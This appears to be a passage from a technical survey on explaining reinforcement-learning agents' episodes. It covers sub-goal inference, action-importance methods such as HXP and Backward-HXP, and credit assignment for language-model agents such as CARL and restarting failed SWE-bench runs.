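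SSX also needs a set of distinct states and a way to calculate or simulate the moves between them. Luss and colleagues leave continuous states, such as the exact joint angles of a robot, to future work. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) handles such states by describing them with a limited set of simple statements, called predicates. The method then estimates how likely the agent is to choose each action and how likely each outcome is, and records these probabilities in a graph. Using predicates makes the graph smaller and may make it easier to read, but the graph leaves out anything they don't record. If no predicate records whether the agent is holding the key, for example, the graph can't show that the agent went to fetch it.

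## Inferring sub-goals from the actions taken

While SSX relies on the policy's likely paths, other methods infer sub-goals from the recorded actions. For example, if the agent turned left, and turning left helps it fetch the key but not reach the door, it was probably going for the key.

The idea of inferring goals from actions comes from cognitive science. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) modelled how people do this. The model assumed that people expect others to act more or less rationally, given the constraints of their surroundings, and then look for the goal that would make the behaviour rational. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) gave this reasoning its usual name, inverse planning. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015) extended it to tasks with several parts, where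 the observer has to infer a sequence of sub-goals.

### From actions to a sub-goal

The first ingredient is a rule for how likely each action is under each candidate sub-goal g. Imagine a task whose only reward is at g, and let Q(s,a|g) be the return that an ideal agent could expect in that task after taking action a in state s. The usual rule is

π(a|s,g) = exp[β·Q(s,a|g)] / Σ exp[β·Q(s,b|g)],

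where the sum runs over all available actions b. Actions that serve the sub-goal better are more likely. The number β says how reliably the agent picks the best one: at β = 0 it acts at random, and at a very high β it almost never makes a mistake. These Q values are not the agent's own. The observer calculates them for each candidate, which requires knowing how the environment works.

Bayes' rule then turns the probabilities of the actions into a probability for each sub-goal:

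p(g | actions) ∝ p(g) · π(a₁|s₁,g) · π(a₂|s₂,g) · …

Here p(g) is the probability of sub-goal g before the observer sees any actions. Suppose the candidates are the key and the door, equally likely at first. The agent has three possible moves, and it makes the best move for its sub-goal with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1.

| Move | Probability if heading for the key | Probability if heading for the door | Chance that it is heading for the key |
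|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1/2 |
| Towards both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1/2 |
| Towards the key, away from the door | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8/9 |
| The same again | 0.8 | 0.1 | 64/65 |

The move towards both places is very likely under either sub-goal, so it leaves the odds even, as would a hundred such moves. As long as the routes to two places coincide, even purposeful-looking actions can't show which one the agent is heading for.

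The early part of a run is hard to interpret. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tested four models that predict an agent's goal from its path so far. The best one was right 14% of the time after a tenth of the path, 36% after half and 56% after the whole path.

The answer also depends on the assumed 0.8 and 0.1. An agent with odd habits, such as always keeping close to the left wall, will make moves that look like evidence for whatever lies on the left. *GRAIL* (Elhadad and Meneguzzi, 2026) addresses this by learning a separate policy for each candidate goal from examples of how agents actually pursue it, mistakes included, and then checking which policy best fits the observed path. For agents with a systematic bias, this raised the F1 score by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Applying the method to a trained agent requires examples already labelled with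 the right goal. These are easy to get if the agent takes its goal as an instruction, but most agents don't.

### When the sub-goal changes

An episode usually has more than one sub-goal, so the second ingredient is a model of switching. In a simple version, the agent keeps its sub-goal from one step to the next with probability 0.95 and changes it with probability 0.05. The probability of a whole sequence of sub-goals is then

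p(g₁, …, g_T | actions) ∝ p(g₁) · Π p(gₜ|gₜ₋₁) · Π π(aₜ|sₜ,gₜ),

where the first product covers the changes of sub-goal and the second covers the actions.

This helps to tell mistakes from changes of plan. Suppose the agent makes several moves towards the key, one towards the door, and then several more towards the key. It may have been heading for the key all along and made one mistake, which lowers the probability by a factor of 8. Or it may have switched to the door and back. Each switch lowers the probability by a factor of 19 (0.95/0.05), so two switches lower it by a factor of 361, which makes one mistake about 45 times as likely as two switches.

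If the agent instead keeps going towards the door, each move multiplies the odds of a switch by 8, while the factor of 19 against a switch applies only once. The odds are therefore 19 to 8 against a switch after one move and 64 to 19 in favour after two.

Because the episode is over, the observer can also use later steps to interpret earlier ones. Suppose an agent makes one move towards both places and then one towards the key alone. The chance that it was heading for the key at the first move is 50% based on that move alone, and 85% once the second is included. The whole increase comes from assuming that agents tend to keep their sub-goals, since the first move is equally likely under either sub-goal.

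Sub-goals can remain ambiguous even in hindsight. If the key lies on the only path to the door, "to the key, then to the door" and "to the door, collecting the key on the way" predict the same moves. Only picking up the key could favour one explanation, and it won't if the agent collects items automatically by walking over them.

### Leaving the number of sub-goals open

The number of sub-goals in an episode is usually unknown in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) does not fix this number beforehand, which is what "nonparametric" means here. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour.

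In their time-based model, every step of the episode links to one step, with probabilities

p(step t links to step u) ∝ f(|t − u|) if u ≠ t, and ν if u = t.

The function f gets smaller as the steps get further apart. All steps connected by links, directly or through other steps, share a sub-goal, so nearby steps tend to end up in the same group. The number of sub-goals is the number of connected groups. With a larger ν, more steps link to themselves, which tends to produce more groups. An algorithm redraws the links one at a time, favouring arrangements in which a single sub-goal explains all the actions in a group well. This gives a probability for every candidate sub-goal for each group.

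A second version links states instead of steps, so the agent always has the same sub-goal in the same state. This should suit a trained agent with a fixed policy if the recorded state includes everything the policy uses. If the recording leaves out whether the agent is holding the key, the agent may pass the same spot twice with different sub-goals, and the time-based version is the better choice.

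Šošić and colleagues also found two problems with the usual rule for the probability of an action. Multiplying the imagined reward at the sub-goal by ten makes the agent look more reliable, although the task is the same. The rule also gives some places a high probability of being the sub-goal for reasons that have little to do with the agent's choices. On a grid where the agent had walked straight up, these included the upper corners, because an agent that bumps into walls there would stay in the corner and keep collecting the imagined reward.

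Discounting biases the inference towards nearby sub-goals. With γ = 0.9 and β = 10, a correct move is about 4.7 times as likely as one that adds two steps when the reward is two steps away, but only about 1.3 times as likely when it is 20 steps away. An equally direct walk would therefore be much stronger evidence for a nearby sub-goal than for a distant one.

To fix this, Šošić and colleagues rescale the Q values in each state so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In the key-and-door example, this gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 if the two poorer moves are equally bad and β is the natural logarithm of 8. However, if only two actions are available and they are almost equally good, rescaling still gives them 1 and 0, so a choice that hardly mattered counts as strong evidence.

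Šošić and colleagues tested the time-based model on a robot arm that people had guided by hand through eight sets of movements, and compared its sub-goals with ones they had marked themselves. On average, the model's errors in locating the sub-goals were more than 70% smaller than those of a 2012 method by Michini and How, which ignores the order of the steps. In most cases the error was about the size of one grid square, or 1 cm. These figures use the median error in each recording, which they chose because errors rose sharply around the moments when the sub-goal changed. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the model can locate sub-goals than that it can detect when they change. They point out that their own labels were also somewhat subjective at those moments.

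The results also show that many sub-goals can fit the same path. In one stretch, the simulated agent walked around the right-hand end of a wall. The model spread probability over a large area beyond the wall, since an agent heading anywhere in that area could have taken the same route. It gave little probability to the upper left, because an agent heading there would more likely have gone around the other end. Naming only the most probable square would hide this uncertainty.

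Users must also decide whether a sub-goal has to be a place the agent visited. Michini and How suggested this restriction, and Šošić and colleagues used it for the robot arm. It reduces the computation, but it is a poor choice for failed episodes. If the episode ended while the agent was on its way to the door, the method could only choose a square along the way, because the agent never reached the door. Allowing unvisited places can also produce a simpler explanation. If an agent strays from its path and then returns to it, one distant goal can explain both parts of the walk.

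Calculating a separate set of Q values for every candidate is feasible only when there are fairly few states and actions. Šošić and colleagues leave larger and continuous problems to approximations.

### Learning where to cut

Other methods train neural networks on many recorded runs at once to divide each run into stretches. The sub-goals they find are meant to help agents learn or plan.

Paul, van Baar and Roy-Chowdhury (2019), in *Learning from Trajectories via Subgoal Discovery*, assume that successful runs pass through the same groups of states in the same order. The user chooses the number of groups. The method first cuts every run into that many equal parts and trains a network to predict which part each state belongs to. It then relabels the states with the network's predictions, adjusted to keep the parts in order, and repeats the training and relabeling until the labels hardly change.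 A new agent earns extra reward whenever it moves to the next group.

In a game where a ball has to roll through the gaps between rings, four sub-goals matched the four bottlenecks. In two tasks with a four-legged robot and no such bottlenecks, the method divided the path into roughly equal parts. The method also starts with equal parts, so these divisions are weak evidence of what the robot was heading for. This hardly matters for training, because regular rewards along the way help wherever they fall. That is probably why ten or more sub-goals led to much faster learning than five in the longer robot task.

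Kujanpää, Pajarinen and Ilin (2023), in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning with Vector Quantized Models*, let the number and length of the stretches vary. A network called the detector starts at the beginning of a run and picks one of the next H states as the first sub-goal. It then moves to that state and picks another, until it reaches the end. For each stretch, the detector's reward is

R = Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ,g) − α.

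The sum measures how well a second network predicts the recorded actions when given the sub-goal g. The penalty α discourages unnecessary cuts. Both networks are trained together.

The penalty α discourages changes of sub-goal, as the switching probability does. In the key-and-door example, a switch lowers the probability by a factor of 19, which corresponds to an α of about 2.9. Each move that suits the new sub-goal but not the old one offsets about 2.1 of this penalty, so a cut is worthwhile after two such moves. The 0.05 in the example is the probability that the agent switches, whereas Kujanpää and colleagues intended α to keep the number of stretches small so that planning would be efficient. An α that is good for planning may therefore be too high or too low to describe how often a particular agent changes its sub-goal.

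Either method would need several changes to explain an agent. Both learn from expert runs, so the user would have to retrain them on runs of the agent in question, including its failures. Both would also need a way to represent a sub-goal the agent never reached, because Kujanpää and colleagues' detector selects only states that the run later reached, and Paul and colleagues require every run to end at the goal. The output would need translating too, since a person can't tell from a numbered group of states or a raw game position that the agent was after the key. Someone would also have to check that the cuts reflect this agent's choices, because a cut can make actions easier to predict even when the agent's aim hasn't changed.

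### Places that are easy to reach

An agent that fetches the key also passes through many other places, and some of them, such as the corridor, lie on almost every route. An observer who looked only at which places the agent reached might mistake reaching the corridor for a sub-goal.

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, correct for this with a normalising term. Their method, CIRL, infers the goal behind a single demonstration so that another agent can imitate it. For a path τ, the probability of a goal g is

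p(g|τ) ∝ p(g) · exp[Σ r_g(sₜ,aₜ) − log Z_g],

where r_g is the reward for reaching g. Z_g is the average of exp(total reward for g) over the paths that the environment allows. It is large if most paths reach g anyway, and subtracting its logarithm makes reaching an easy goal count for less.

For example, suppose that 90% of possible paths pass through the corridor and 10% reach the key, and that reaching either place earns an imagined reward of 2. The recorded path does both. The two goals are equally probable without the normalising term, but including it raises the key's probability to about 80%, because few possible paths reach the key.

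Wantlin and colleagues prove that leaving out the term can lead to the wrong answer. An earlier method, forward-backward representations, infers the reward from the places a demonstrator visits. Wantlin and colleagues show that in at least one task this method imitates the wrong policy, even if it has learned the best policy for every possible reward. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens in practice. The rule for action probabilities used earlier has its own normalising term, the sum over the available actions. But the corner problem that Šošić and colleagues found shows that this term doesn't remove every advantage of easily reached places.

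Z_g is hard to calculate because it covers every possible path. CIRL avoids calculating it by training a network on practice runs by its own policy. In each run, the policy tries to reach a chosen goal, and the network learns to recover that goal from the run. Each step contributes a separate factor to the network's estimate of the goal, so the method also works on part of a run. In one example with a four-legged robot, the probabilities became concentrated around the true goal as the network received more of the path.

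Wantlin and colleagues infer one goal for the whole run and leave multiple sub-goals to future work, which is the main limitation for explaining episodes. Since every step has its own factor, adding a switching model should be possible. Their tests mostly measure how much of the expert's reward the imitator earns, which is only indirect evidence that the inferred goal was right.

### Agents that set their own sub-goals

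For some agents, sub-goals don't need to be inferred. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy chooses a sub-goal and a low-level policy chooses actions to reach it. The sub-goal is an input to the low-level policy, so it can be read directly at every step.

Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, use these sub-goals to interpret single decisions. Their simulated agent has to visit two places, one on the left and one on the right, in either order. An obstacle stands on the way to the left one. The researchers split the agent's Q values into one part for navigation and one for avoiding the obstacle.

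For an ordinary agent halfway between the two places, the Q values slightly favoured a step east. This didn't show whether the agent would continue to the right or go around the obstacle to the left, so an observer couldn't judge whether it was giving the obstacle enough weight. The hierarchical agent's sub-goal removed this ambiguity. When the sub-goal lay behind the obstacle, the obstacle contributed ten times as much to the value of a step east as when the sub-goal lay elsewhere, even though the step led to the same position.

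The main drawback is that the agent has to be hierarchical from the start. Rietz and colleagues designed the two levels by hand and rewarded the high-level policy for choosing sub-goals reachable within ten steps, so the spacing of the sub-goals partly reflects that design. They had not yet tested whether the explanations help people. Still, agents like this one could help check the inference methods, because the agents' true sub-goals are known.

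### Simulated futures

With a simulator, an explainer can also see directly where an ordinary agent would go next. In *SPOTting the Future*, Gozlan and Goldman (2026) draw 100 actions from the policy in the current state, simulate one outcome for each different action, and repeat this from every new state. This produces a tree of possible futures, where each branch records how often its action was drawn. They compare the path with the highest counts to the path that begins with the second most frequent action.

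Gozlan and Goldman applied SPOT to an agent that controls the traffic lights at a simulated junction. During one test, a stopped car blocked a lane beyond the range of the sensors, so the agent's observations looked normal while a queue built up. At one step in this period, SPOT advised a human operator to override the agent, because the simulated future after a different signal looked better. An explanation based only on the current observation gave no such warning. The case study shows individual decisions, and they have not yet tested the advice with users.

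SPOT describes possible futures but does not name sub-goals, so a viewer would still have to work out what the likely futures have in common. Its tree was three decisions deep, which covers 15 seconds of traffic. To explain a finished episode, one could build a tree at each of several recorded steps and look for where the expected destination changes. As with SSX, though, an unlikely episode can differ from the predicted futures.

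### Whether any behaviour fits some list of sub-goals

A more basic objection is that this kind of inference can't fail, because a path always fits its own final state as a goal. The problem gets worse if the observer can add more sub-goals. Šošić and colleagues note that their state-based model can reproduce any optimal policy by giving every state its own sub-goal. Similarly, an observer of a recorded run could name each next state as the sub-goal of the step before it, which would fit the run perfectly but explain nothing about it.

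One way to avoid inferring too many sub-goals is to penalize complexity. In the key-and-door example, a direct walk of 12 steps to the key fits one sub-goal as well as it fits 12, but the longer list needs 11 switches, and each switch makes it 19 times less likely. The model of Šošić and colleagues has a further penalty because it averages over all candidate places for each group of steps. An additional sub-goal must therefore improve the fit enough to outweigh the extra uncertainty about where it is.

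Penalties only help to choose among the listed candidates, though. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among them, so if the list contains only the key and the door, even an agent that wanders at random will appear to be heading for one of them. The list should therefore include an agent with no sub-goal that picks each of its three available moves with probability 1/3. If all 12 moves taken lead towards the key, the key is about 36,500 times as good an explanation as random wandering, but if only four do, wandering is about 460 times as good an explanation as the key.

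The other reply is to test the sub-goals on behaviour that the observer didn't use to infer them. Baker and colleagues used inferred goals to predict what an agent would do in new situations or after its surroundings changed. An observer can't make such predictions from a list with one sub-goal per step, but can from a sub-goal like "heading for the key". If someone moves the key, the agent should go to its new location.

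In a small example from *Correlation Priors for Reinforcement Learning*, Alt, Šošić and Koeppl (2019) watched an agent in part of a grid with walls and predicted its actions in the rest. A model that extended the observed actions to neighbouring squares predicted moves that failed to steer around the walls. A model that assumed neighbouring squares have related sub-goals did visibly better, since a shared destination can require different moves on either side of a wall. A model that used sub-goals without assuming they were related tended to predict that the agent would head for the middle of the grid from squares it had not visited, because that was the average of all possible destinations.

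Successful prediction is good evidence that a list of sub-goals captures a regularity in the agent's behavior, but it doesn't prove that the agent has those sub-goals. For example, the state-based model of Šošić and colleagues recovered the policy better than the competing methods on randomly generated tasks with 100 states, even when rewards were spread over so many states that a few sub-goals no longer naturally described the agent's objective. Determining whether a network represents the key as a target requires looking inside the network.

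## Working backwards from the outcome to key actions and sub-goals

In the key-and-door episode, picking up the key matters because the agent needs it to open the door. A list of key steps leaves out that reason, and a list of sub-goals doesn't show which actions made a difference. One line of work tries to show both which actions mattered and why. It starts from something that was true at the end of the episode and finds the action that contributed most to making it true. It then works out which conditions that action required and looks for the earlier action that contributed most to meeting them.

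### Importance for a chosen condition

The work began with History eXplanation via Predicates (HXP), a method by Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2023), in *Predicate-based explanation of a Reinforcement Learning agent via action importance evaluation*. The user names a predicate, a condition on states that is either true or false and that holds at the end of the episode. It could be that the agent won, that it lost, or that it ended up in a certain part of the map. The importance of action a in state s is

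I(s,a) = u(s,a) − average of u(s,b) over the other actions b,

where u(s,a) is the probability that the condition holds k steps later if the agent takes action a and then follows its policy. By default, k is the length of the episode. A score of 1 means that the condition always follows from the agent's action and never from the others, and −1 means the reverse. At 0, the action is no better or worse for the condition than the average alternative.

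If the condition is success in the key-and-door task, and k is large enough for the agent to finish, HXP is the same as replacing the action with a random different one. Picking up the key scores 0.50. HXP also lets the user choose the condition. A user could ask which action left the agent with a nearly empty battery, even if the reward doesn't depend on the battery.

Saulières and colleagues demonstrate this with four simulated drones that spread out over a windy map to observe as much of it as possible. In one run, the researchers asked why each drone ended up in a different quarter of the map. One drone's first action scored 0.819 because it took the drone out of a quarter it shared with another drone, and none of its later actions scored above 0.025. In another run, they asked why a drone had earned the maximum reward. Its first action scored −0.339 because it brought the drone closer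 to a neighbour, and its second scored 0.475 because it began to move away.

The scores measure how likely each action made the outcome, which may not show how the outcome came about. In *Frozen Lake*, an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. It moves in its chosen direction 60% of the time and slips to each side 20% of the time. In a five-step run that ended in a hole, the second action had the highest score, 0.315, because it carried at least a 60% chance of falling into a nearby hole. But the agent slipped and missed that hole. The other four actions had negative scores, so each made a fall less likely than the average alternative would have. HXP therefore highlighted a near miss, although the agent fell later, after a comparatively good choice. Saulières and colleagues suggest extending the method to highlight important transitions as well as actions, which could show the role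 of chance.

### Why long episodes are a problem

To calculate the probabilities exactly, HXP follows every possible future. In the board game Connect 4, the opponent has up to seven replies to each move, so five moves can lead to 16,807 futures and 12 moves to almost 14 billion. HXP must repeat the calculation for every available action at every step of the episode.

Saulières and colleagues prove that a cleverer calculation can't always avoid the problem. They imagine an agent that jumps at random between the points of a network, colouring each one red and never returning to any. The condition is that all the red points are directly linked. Its probability depends on how many groups of the same number of points are fully linked, so any method that calculates the probability also counts those groups. Counting them is a standard hard problem in complexity theory, classed as #W[1]-hard.

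The proof concerns the worst case. On a small map, many possible futures pass through the same squares, so a program can keep one probability per square and update it at every step. The computation then grows only in proportion to the length of the episode. This doesn't help in the network example, where a state includes the colour of every point, or in Connect 4, which has an enormous number of possible boards.

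To save time, Saulières and colleagues follow every outcome for the first part of each future, but only the most likely outcome for the last n steps. On the ice, this means assuming the agent doesn't slip in those steps. In Connect 4, using n = 4 in five-step runs cut the average time from 21.5 to 0.33 seconds.

They compared the approximate and exact scores with a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, and the averages were between 0.918 and 0.995. The measure compares the error with the largest possible error, so even a poor approximation can score high. In one lost game of Connect 4, giving every action a score of zero would have achieved a similarity of 0.919. A more informative measure is how often the approximate and exact scores ranked the same action first. Averaged over the values of n, this happened in 87% to 89% of runs in Frozen Lake and the drone task, but only 76% in Connect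 4.

Random sampling is another option. With 400 simulated futures per action, the standard error of each probability is at most 0.025, however long the episode. Sampling can't reliably rank actions whose scores differ by only 0.01, but such small differences are rarely worth explaining. Saulières and colleagues did not compare their approximation with sampling.

### Backward-HXP and Bob's dinner

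Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2024), in *Backward Explanations via Redefinition of Predicates*, deal with long episodes by considering only a few actions at a time. Their method, Backward-HXP, works as follows:

1. Score the last l actions of the episode as in HXP, but look only l steps ahead.
2. Choose the action with the highest score and take the state just before it.
3. Find a set of features of that state that is enough to make the condition at least as likely as it was there.
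4. Make those features the new condition, treat that state as the end of the episode, and repeat.

The method stops when it reaches the start of the episode, or when there is no chance of meeting the condition within l steps from the chosen state.

In the paper's example, a man called Bob works, shops, watches TV, naps, eats, waters the plants and reads, and at the end of the day he is not hungry. Five features describe his state: whether he is hungry, whether he is happy, whether he is tired, whether his fridge is full and whether his car has a full tank. Among his last four actions, eating scores highest. Just before he ate, he was hungry and his fridge was full. These two features are enough whatever the other three are, so together they become the new condition. Among the four actions before the meal, shopping did most to bring this condition about. The resulting explanation is that Bob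 is not hungry because he went shopping and then ate.

In the key-and-door episode, the method might first pick the action that opened the door. It could then reduce the state before that action to "at the door with the key" and pick the key pickup next, since the agent can't meet that condition without the key. HXP would also score the pickup highly, but it wouldn't show what the key was for.

Saulières and colleagues say that each new condition can be seen as a sub-goal, but this reading needs care. Bob's condition includes being hungry, which he was presumably not trying to achieve, because a hungry Bob with a full fridge is likely to eat. The method finds circumstances from which the policy tends to reach the outcome, and an agent can pass through such circumstances without aiming for them. There is also no agreed answer to check the conditions against. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects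 Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports no known objective method for identifying an agent's "true" sub-goal and suggests that researchers may have to label states by hand.

### When a set of features is enough

Suppose the condition has probability u from the chosen state. A set of features is enough if the condition has probability u or more from at least a fraction δ of all states with those features. The user sets δ. The method starts with every feature of the state and removes them one at a time, putting a feature back only if removing it makes the fraction fall below δ.

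This test can remove features that accompany success without contributing to it. In the key-and-door task with a pillar, the agent is equally likely to succeed from two states that differ only in which side of the pillar it passed, so the method can drop the side from the condition.

As Saulières and colleagues define it, δ = 0.8 in a Connect 4 game means that at least 80% of the positions that meet the condition offer as good a chance of winning as the recorded one did. They describe this as the agent having at least an 80% chance of winning from those positions, which doesn't follow from the definition. The definition also gives every state equal weight, including states the agent would hardly ever reach.

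The full condition lists every minimal set of features that is enough, and finding them all can take too long. If a gate opens when any 10 of 20 switches are on, there are 184,756 such sets. Backward-HXP therefore uses two shortcuts. One is to keep only a single set, which changes "any ten switches are on" to "these ten switches are on". Which ten it keeps depends on the order in which it tries the features.

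The other shortcut estimates the share from at most ten sampled states. With δ = 1, a set of features that is enough in only 90% of states would still pass a ten-state test about a third of the time. From the second round on, Backward-HXP's exact scores refer to approximate conditions, although Saulières and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid approximate scores.

### Three demonstrations

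Saulières and colleagues show one run of 12 actions for each of three tasks. The final conditions were reaching the goal in Frozen Lake, winning in Connect 4, and, in the drone task, a "perfect cover" for one drone, meaning that the area it observed contained no trees and didn't overlap with any other drone's area.

| Task | Actions per round (l) | δ | Highest score in each round, starting from the end | Running time |
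|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 4 | 0.7 | 0.114, 0.102, 0.000 | 2 seconds |
| Connect 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.726, 0.113, 0.003, 0.003 | 10 seconds |
| Drones | 3 | 1.0 | 0.114, 0.008, 0.090, 0.034 | 13 seconds |

In Frozen Lake, the first new condition was to be 13 squares from the starting point. The second specified the agent's exact square, the square it had come from and the position of a nearby hole. No action in the third round made much difference to that condition, so the method stopped. As a check, the researchers had included the total number of holes, a feature that never changes, and the method correctly left it out of every condition.

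In Connect 4, three of the four chosen moves helped set up the winning diagonal. The first new condition left much of the board unspecified, but the second was so detailed that only one board could meet it, given the number of tokens played and the height of the columns.

For the drone, the first new condition required it to be in a certain row with certain squares around it free. Later conditions also specified the positions of two of the other drones. The chosen actions moved the drone away from its neighbours and from trees, which fits the task well. The scores recovered in the third round, so they don't always keep falling.

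### Why the scores fall to almost zero

A condition that only one board can meet is unlikely to hold after any move, so no move can raise its probability by much. Saulières and colleagues observed this in several runs, especially in Connect 4, and describe it as an open problem. Keeping only one of the sufficient sets of features probably contributes to the problem, because it makes each condition narrower than necessary.

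A score of 0.003 could be meaningful if every other action had a probability of zero. But if the condition is an exact position, most recorded moves are necessary to reach it, so the method comes close to naming each recorded state as the sub-goal of the actions before it.

The fixed horizon may make this worse. With l = 3, each move's score depends on whether the condition holds three moves later. A Connect 4 board gains two tokens with each move and reply, so an exact board can occur at only one point in the game. In each of the last two rounds, only the earliest of the three moves had a score above zero, and it came three moves before the target board. The method may therefore have chosen those moves because of their position in the round, which would weaken the evidence from the moves that built the diagonal.

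With a short horizon, a delayed success can also be counted as a failure. For example, an alternative move that wins the game two moves later than the agent's own may be counted as not winning, because the win comes after the horizon ends.

The method can leave out actions that matter more than those it includes. In the first Connect 4 round, it chose the move with a score of 0.726 and worked backwards from there. The explanation omits the last move of the game, which had a score of 0.16 for the win itself, but includes two earlier moves with scores of 0.003. Those two scores are for reaching the next condition in the chain, not for winning.

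Saulières and colleagues warn users that the connection to the outcome can become very weak, because the first new condition is a possible cause of the outcome and the second is a possible cause of the first. One remedy would be to run a replacement test on each chosen action and measure its effect on the original outcome.

### Requirements and cost

Both methods require the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, although the agent doesn't need this function during training. Saulières and colleagues suggest that a learned model of the environment could replace it. In Connect 4, the next state depends on the opponent's move, so the scores also depend on assumptions about how the opponent plays.

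The policy has to be deterministic, and the explainer must be able to query it in states that never occurred in the episode. The states also need features that people can understand. For a video game, Backward-HXP could produce a condition about individual pixels, but few users would understand it. But neither method needs the agent's value function, and both work with any training algorithm. EDGE needs only recordings, but it explains only the final reward.

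If each step has up to b outcomes, an exact HXP score for an episode of k steps involves up to bᵏ futures for each action. The cost of Backward-HXP is roughly

f(n) · bˡ · k,

where n is the number of features and f(n) is the cost of finding a sufficient set. The length of the episode no longer appears as an exponent, so an episode twice as long takes about twice as much work. In the Connect 4 demonstration, looking three moves ahead gives at most 343 futures. A board has 42 cells, and testing each of them on ten sampled boards takes up to about 144,000 futures for each new condition, compared with the almost 14 billion that HXP could face for a single action.

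But the saving depends on the shortcuts. Without sampling, f(n) can grow exponentially with the number of features, and Saulières and colleagues prove that computing a Backward-HXP explanation is still hard in the worst case. The method is therefore best suited to long episodes with few features, and HXP may work better for short episodes with many features.

Neither paper tests its explanations on users or compares them with another method's. In the October 2026 survey, Saulières argues that every explanation method should have at least one user study and finds that only 55 of 238 papers in the field include one. The survey describes HXP and Backward-HXP but reports no user study of either. It is therefore still unknown whether people understand an episode better from a chain of actions and conditions than from a plain list of key steps.

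## Key steps in the episodes of language-model agents

Many reinforcement-learning agents are now language models that search the web, use software tools or write code. Each action is text the agent writes, such as a search query or a command, and the reply becomes part of what it reads next. The agent's state is the whole record of the episode so far.

This makes several of the earlier scores hard to use. The agent has no fixed list of actions from which to pick the best and the worst. Reward often comes only at the end of a run. GRPO, a common training method, compares each run with other attempts at the same question and gives every action in the run the same credit. It doesn't learn a value function, so an explainer has none to reuse. Runs can last a hundred steps or more, and some environments can't return to an earlier state. Researchers have therefore mostly either rerun the agent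 from a recorded step, where the environment allows it, or used another language model to read the record and identify the steps that mattered.

### Resampling one action

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, measure how much the outcome depends on the agent's choice in a given state. They draw many actions from the policy in that state, finish the run after each one, and take the standard deviation of the final rewards:

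C(s) = std[R(s,a′)], with a′ drawn from the policy.

After the sampled action, the agent always writes its most likely text. This removes most of the later randomness, so the deviation reflects the choice of that action.

Researchers tested a search agent on 70 questions, which gave 294 states. In over half of the states, resampling the action had almost no effect on the reward. In about a tenth, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. If the reward were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, between 20% and 80% of the sampled actions in those states would have led to the right answer. States where the agent chose a search query or a page to open mattered more than those where it summarised a page or gave its answer, and early states tended to matter more than late ones. The runs were short, at about four states per question, so the proportions may be different for an agent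 that works for hours.

In one of their examples, the decisive choice was whether to answer or keep searching. The agents had to name the spouse of the singer of "Hold On", who is Rosanne Cash. One agent read that she had married Rodney Crowell in 1979 and gave his name. Another searched once more and found that she had since married John Leventhal, which was the right answer.

Because the samples come from the policy, the score is zero wherever the agent always does the same thing. A low score can therefore mean that the choice doesn't matter, that the agent reliably gets it right, or that it reliably gets it wrong. The score also doesn't show whether the recorded action was good, so CARL's training uses the action's advantage instead.

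Resampling every state takes too much computation for training, so CARL uses the agent's uncertainty instead. It samples actions and averages the negative log of their probabilities, adjusted for length, to get the *action entropy*, which is high when the agent's probability is spread over many different continuations. States with high criticality had higher entropy on average, but the two groups overlapped considerably. The reported effect size implies that a randomly chosen high-criticality state would have higher entropy than a low-criticality one about 71% of the time. Entropy can also be high because the agent could word the same search in many ways.

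CARL starts extra attempts from the high-entropy states and trains only on the actions taken there. With a limit of 32 actions per run, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 59.2 with CARL and 57.4 with GRPO on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, and CARL trained on 72% fewer actions. The saving in computing time can be much smaller, because the agent still has to generate the attempts. In a version limited to ten actions, training took 404 GPU hours instead of 423. When Shen, Zhang and colleagues chose the branching states at random, the result was slightly worse than GRPO's, which suggests that entropy helps identify useful states. But the method works less well for weak models, and they acknowledge that it won't explore alternatives where the model gives a wrong action high probability.

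*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses resampling to explain failures. It redraws a step from the same policy and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes, using Shapley values for steps that interact. Its validation uses synthetic runs, where the right answer is known in advance.

### Restarting a failed run from many of its steps

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, estimate how an agent's chance of success changed over a whole failed run. They rebuild the state of the computer after a recorded step, return the conversation so far to the agent and let it continue many times. The share of successes estimates V(hₜ), where hₜ is the history up to step t. The loss at a step is

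Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ).

This loss is the earlier change in value with the sign reversed, measured with reruns rather than with a learned value function. In a failed run, the losses add up to the chance of success at the start.

The researchers studied a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests that check the solution. The agent attempted each of 150 tasks eight times, and on only 21 of them did it succeed between two and six times. On the others, failure was either rare or close to certain, so there was little to learn from where it happened. The researchers obtained curves for 47 failed runs, using an average of 331 continuations for each. About a quarter of the runs they tried to rebuild didn't replay exactly, because the commands printed values that change between executions.

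In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop in the agent's chance of success accounted for at least half of the total loss. In the other 30, the chance fell over many steps. The largest drop typically came about 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the program. It succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from before that step and in none from after it.

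Even 331 continuations are often too few to identify the exact step with the largest drop. In simulations based on the measured curves, a similar search found it only 28% of the time. It is easier to identify a *point of no return*, after which the agent is very unlikely to succeed. Shen, Tang and colleagues set this at the step from which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%. It came a median of six steps after the largest drop.

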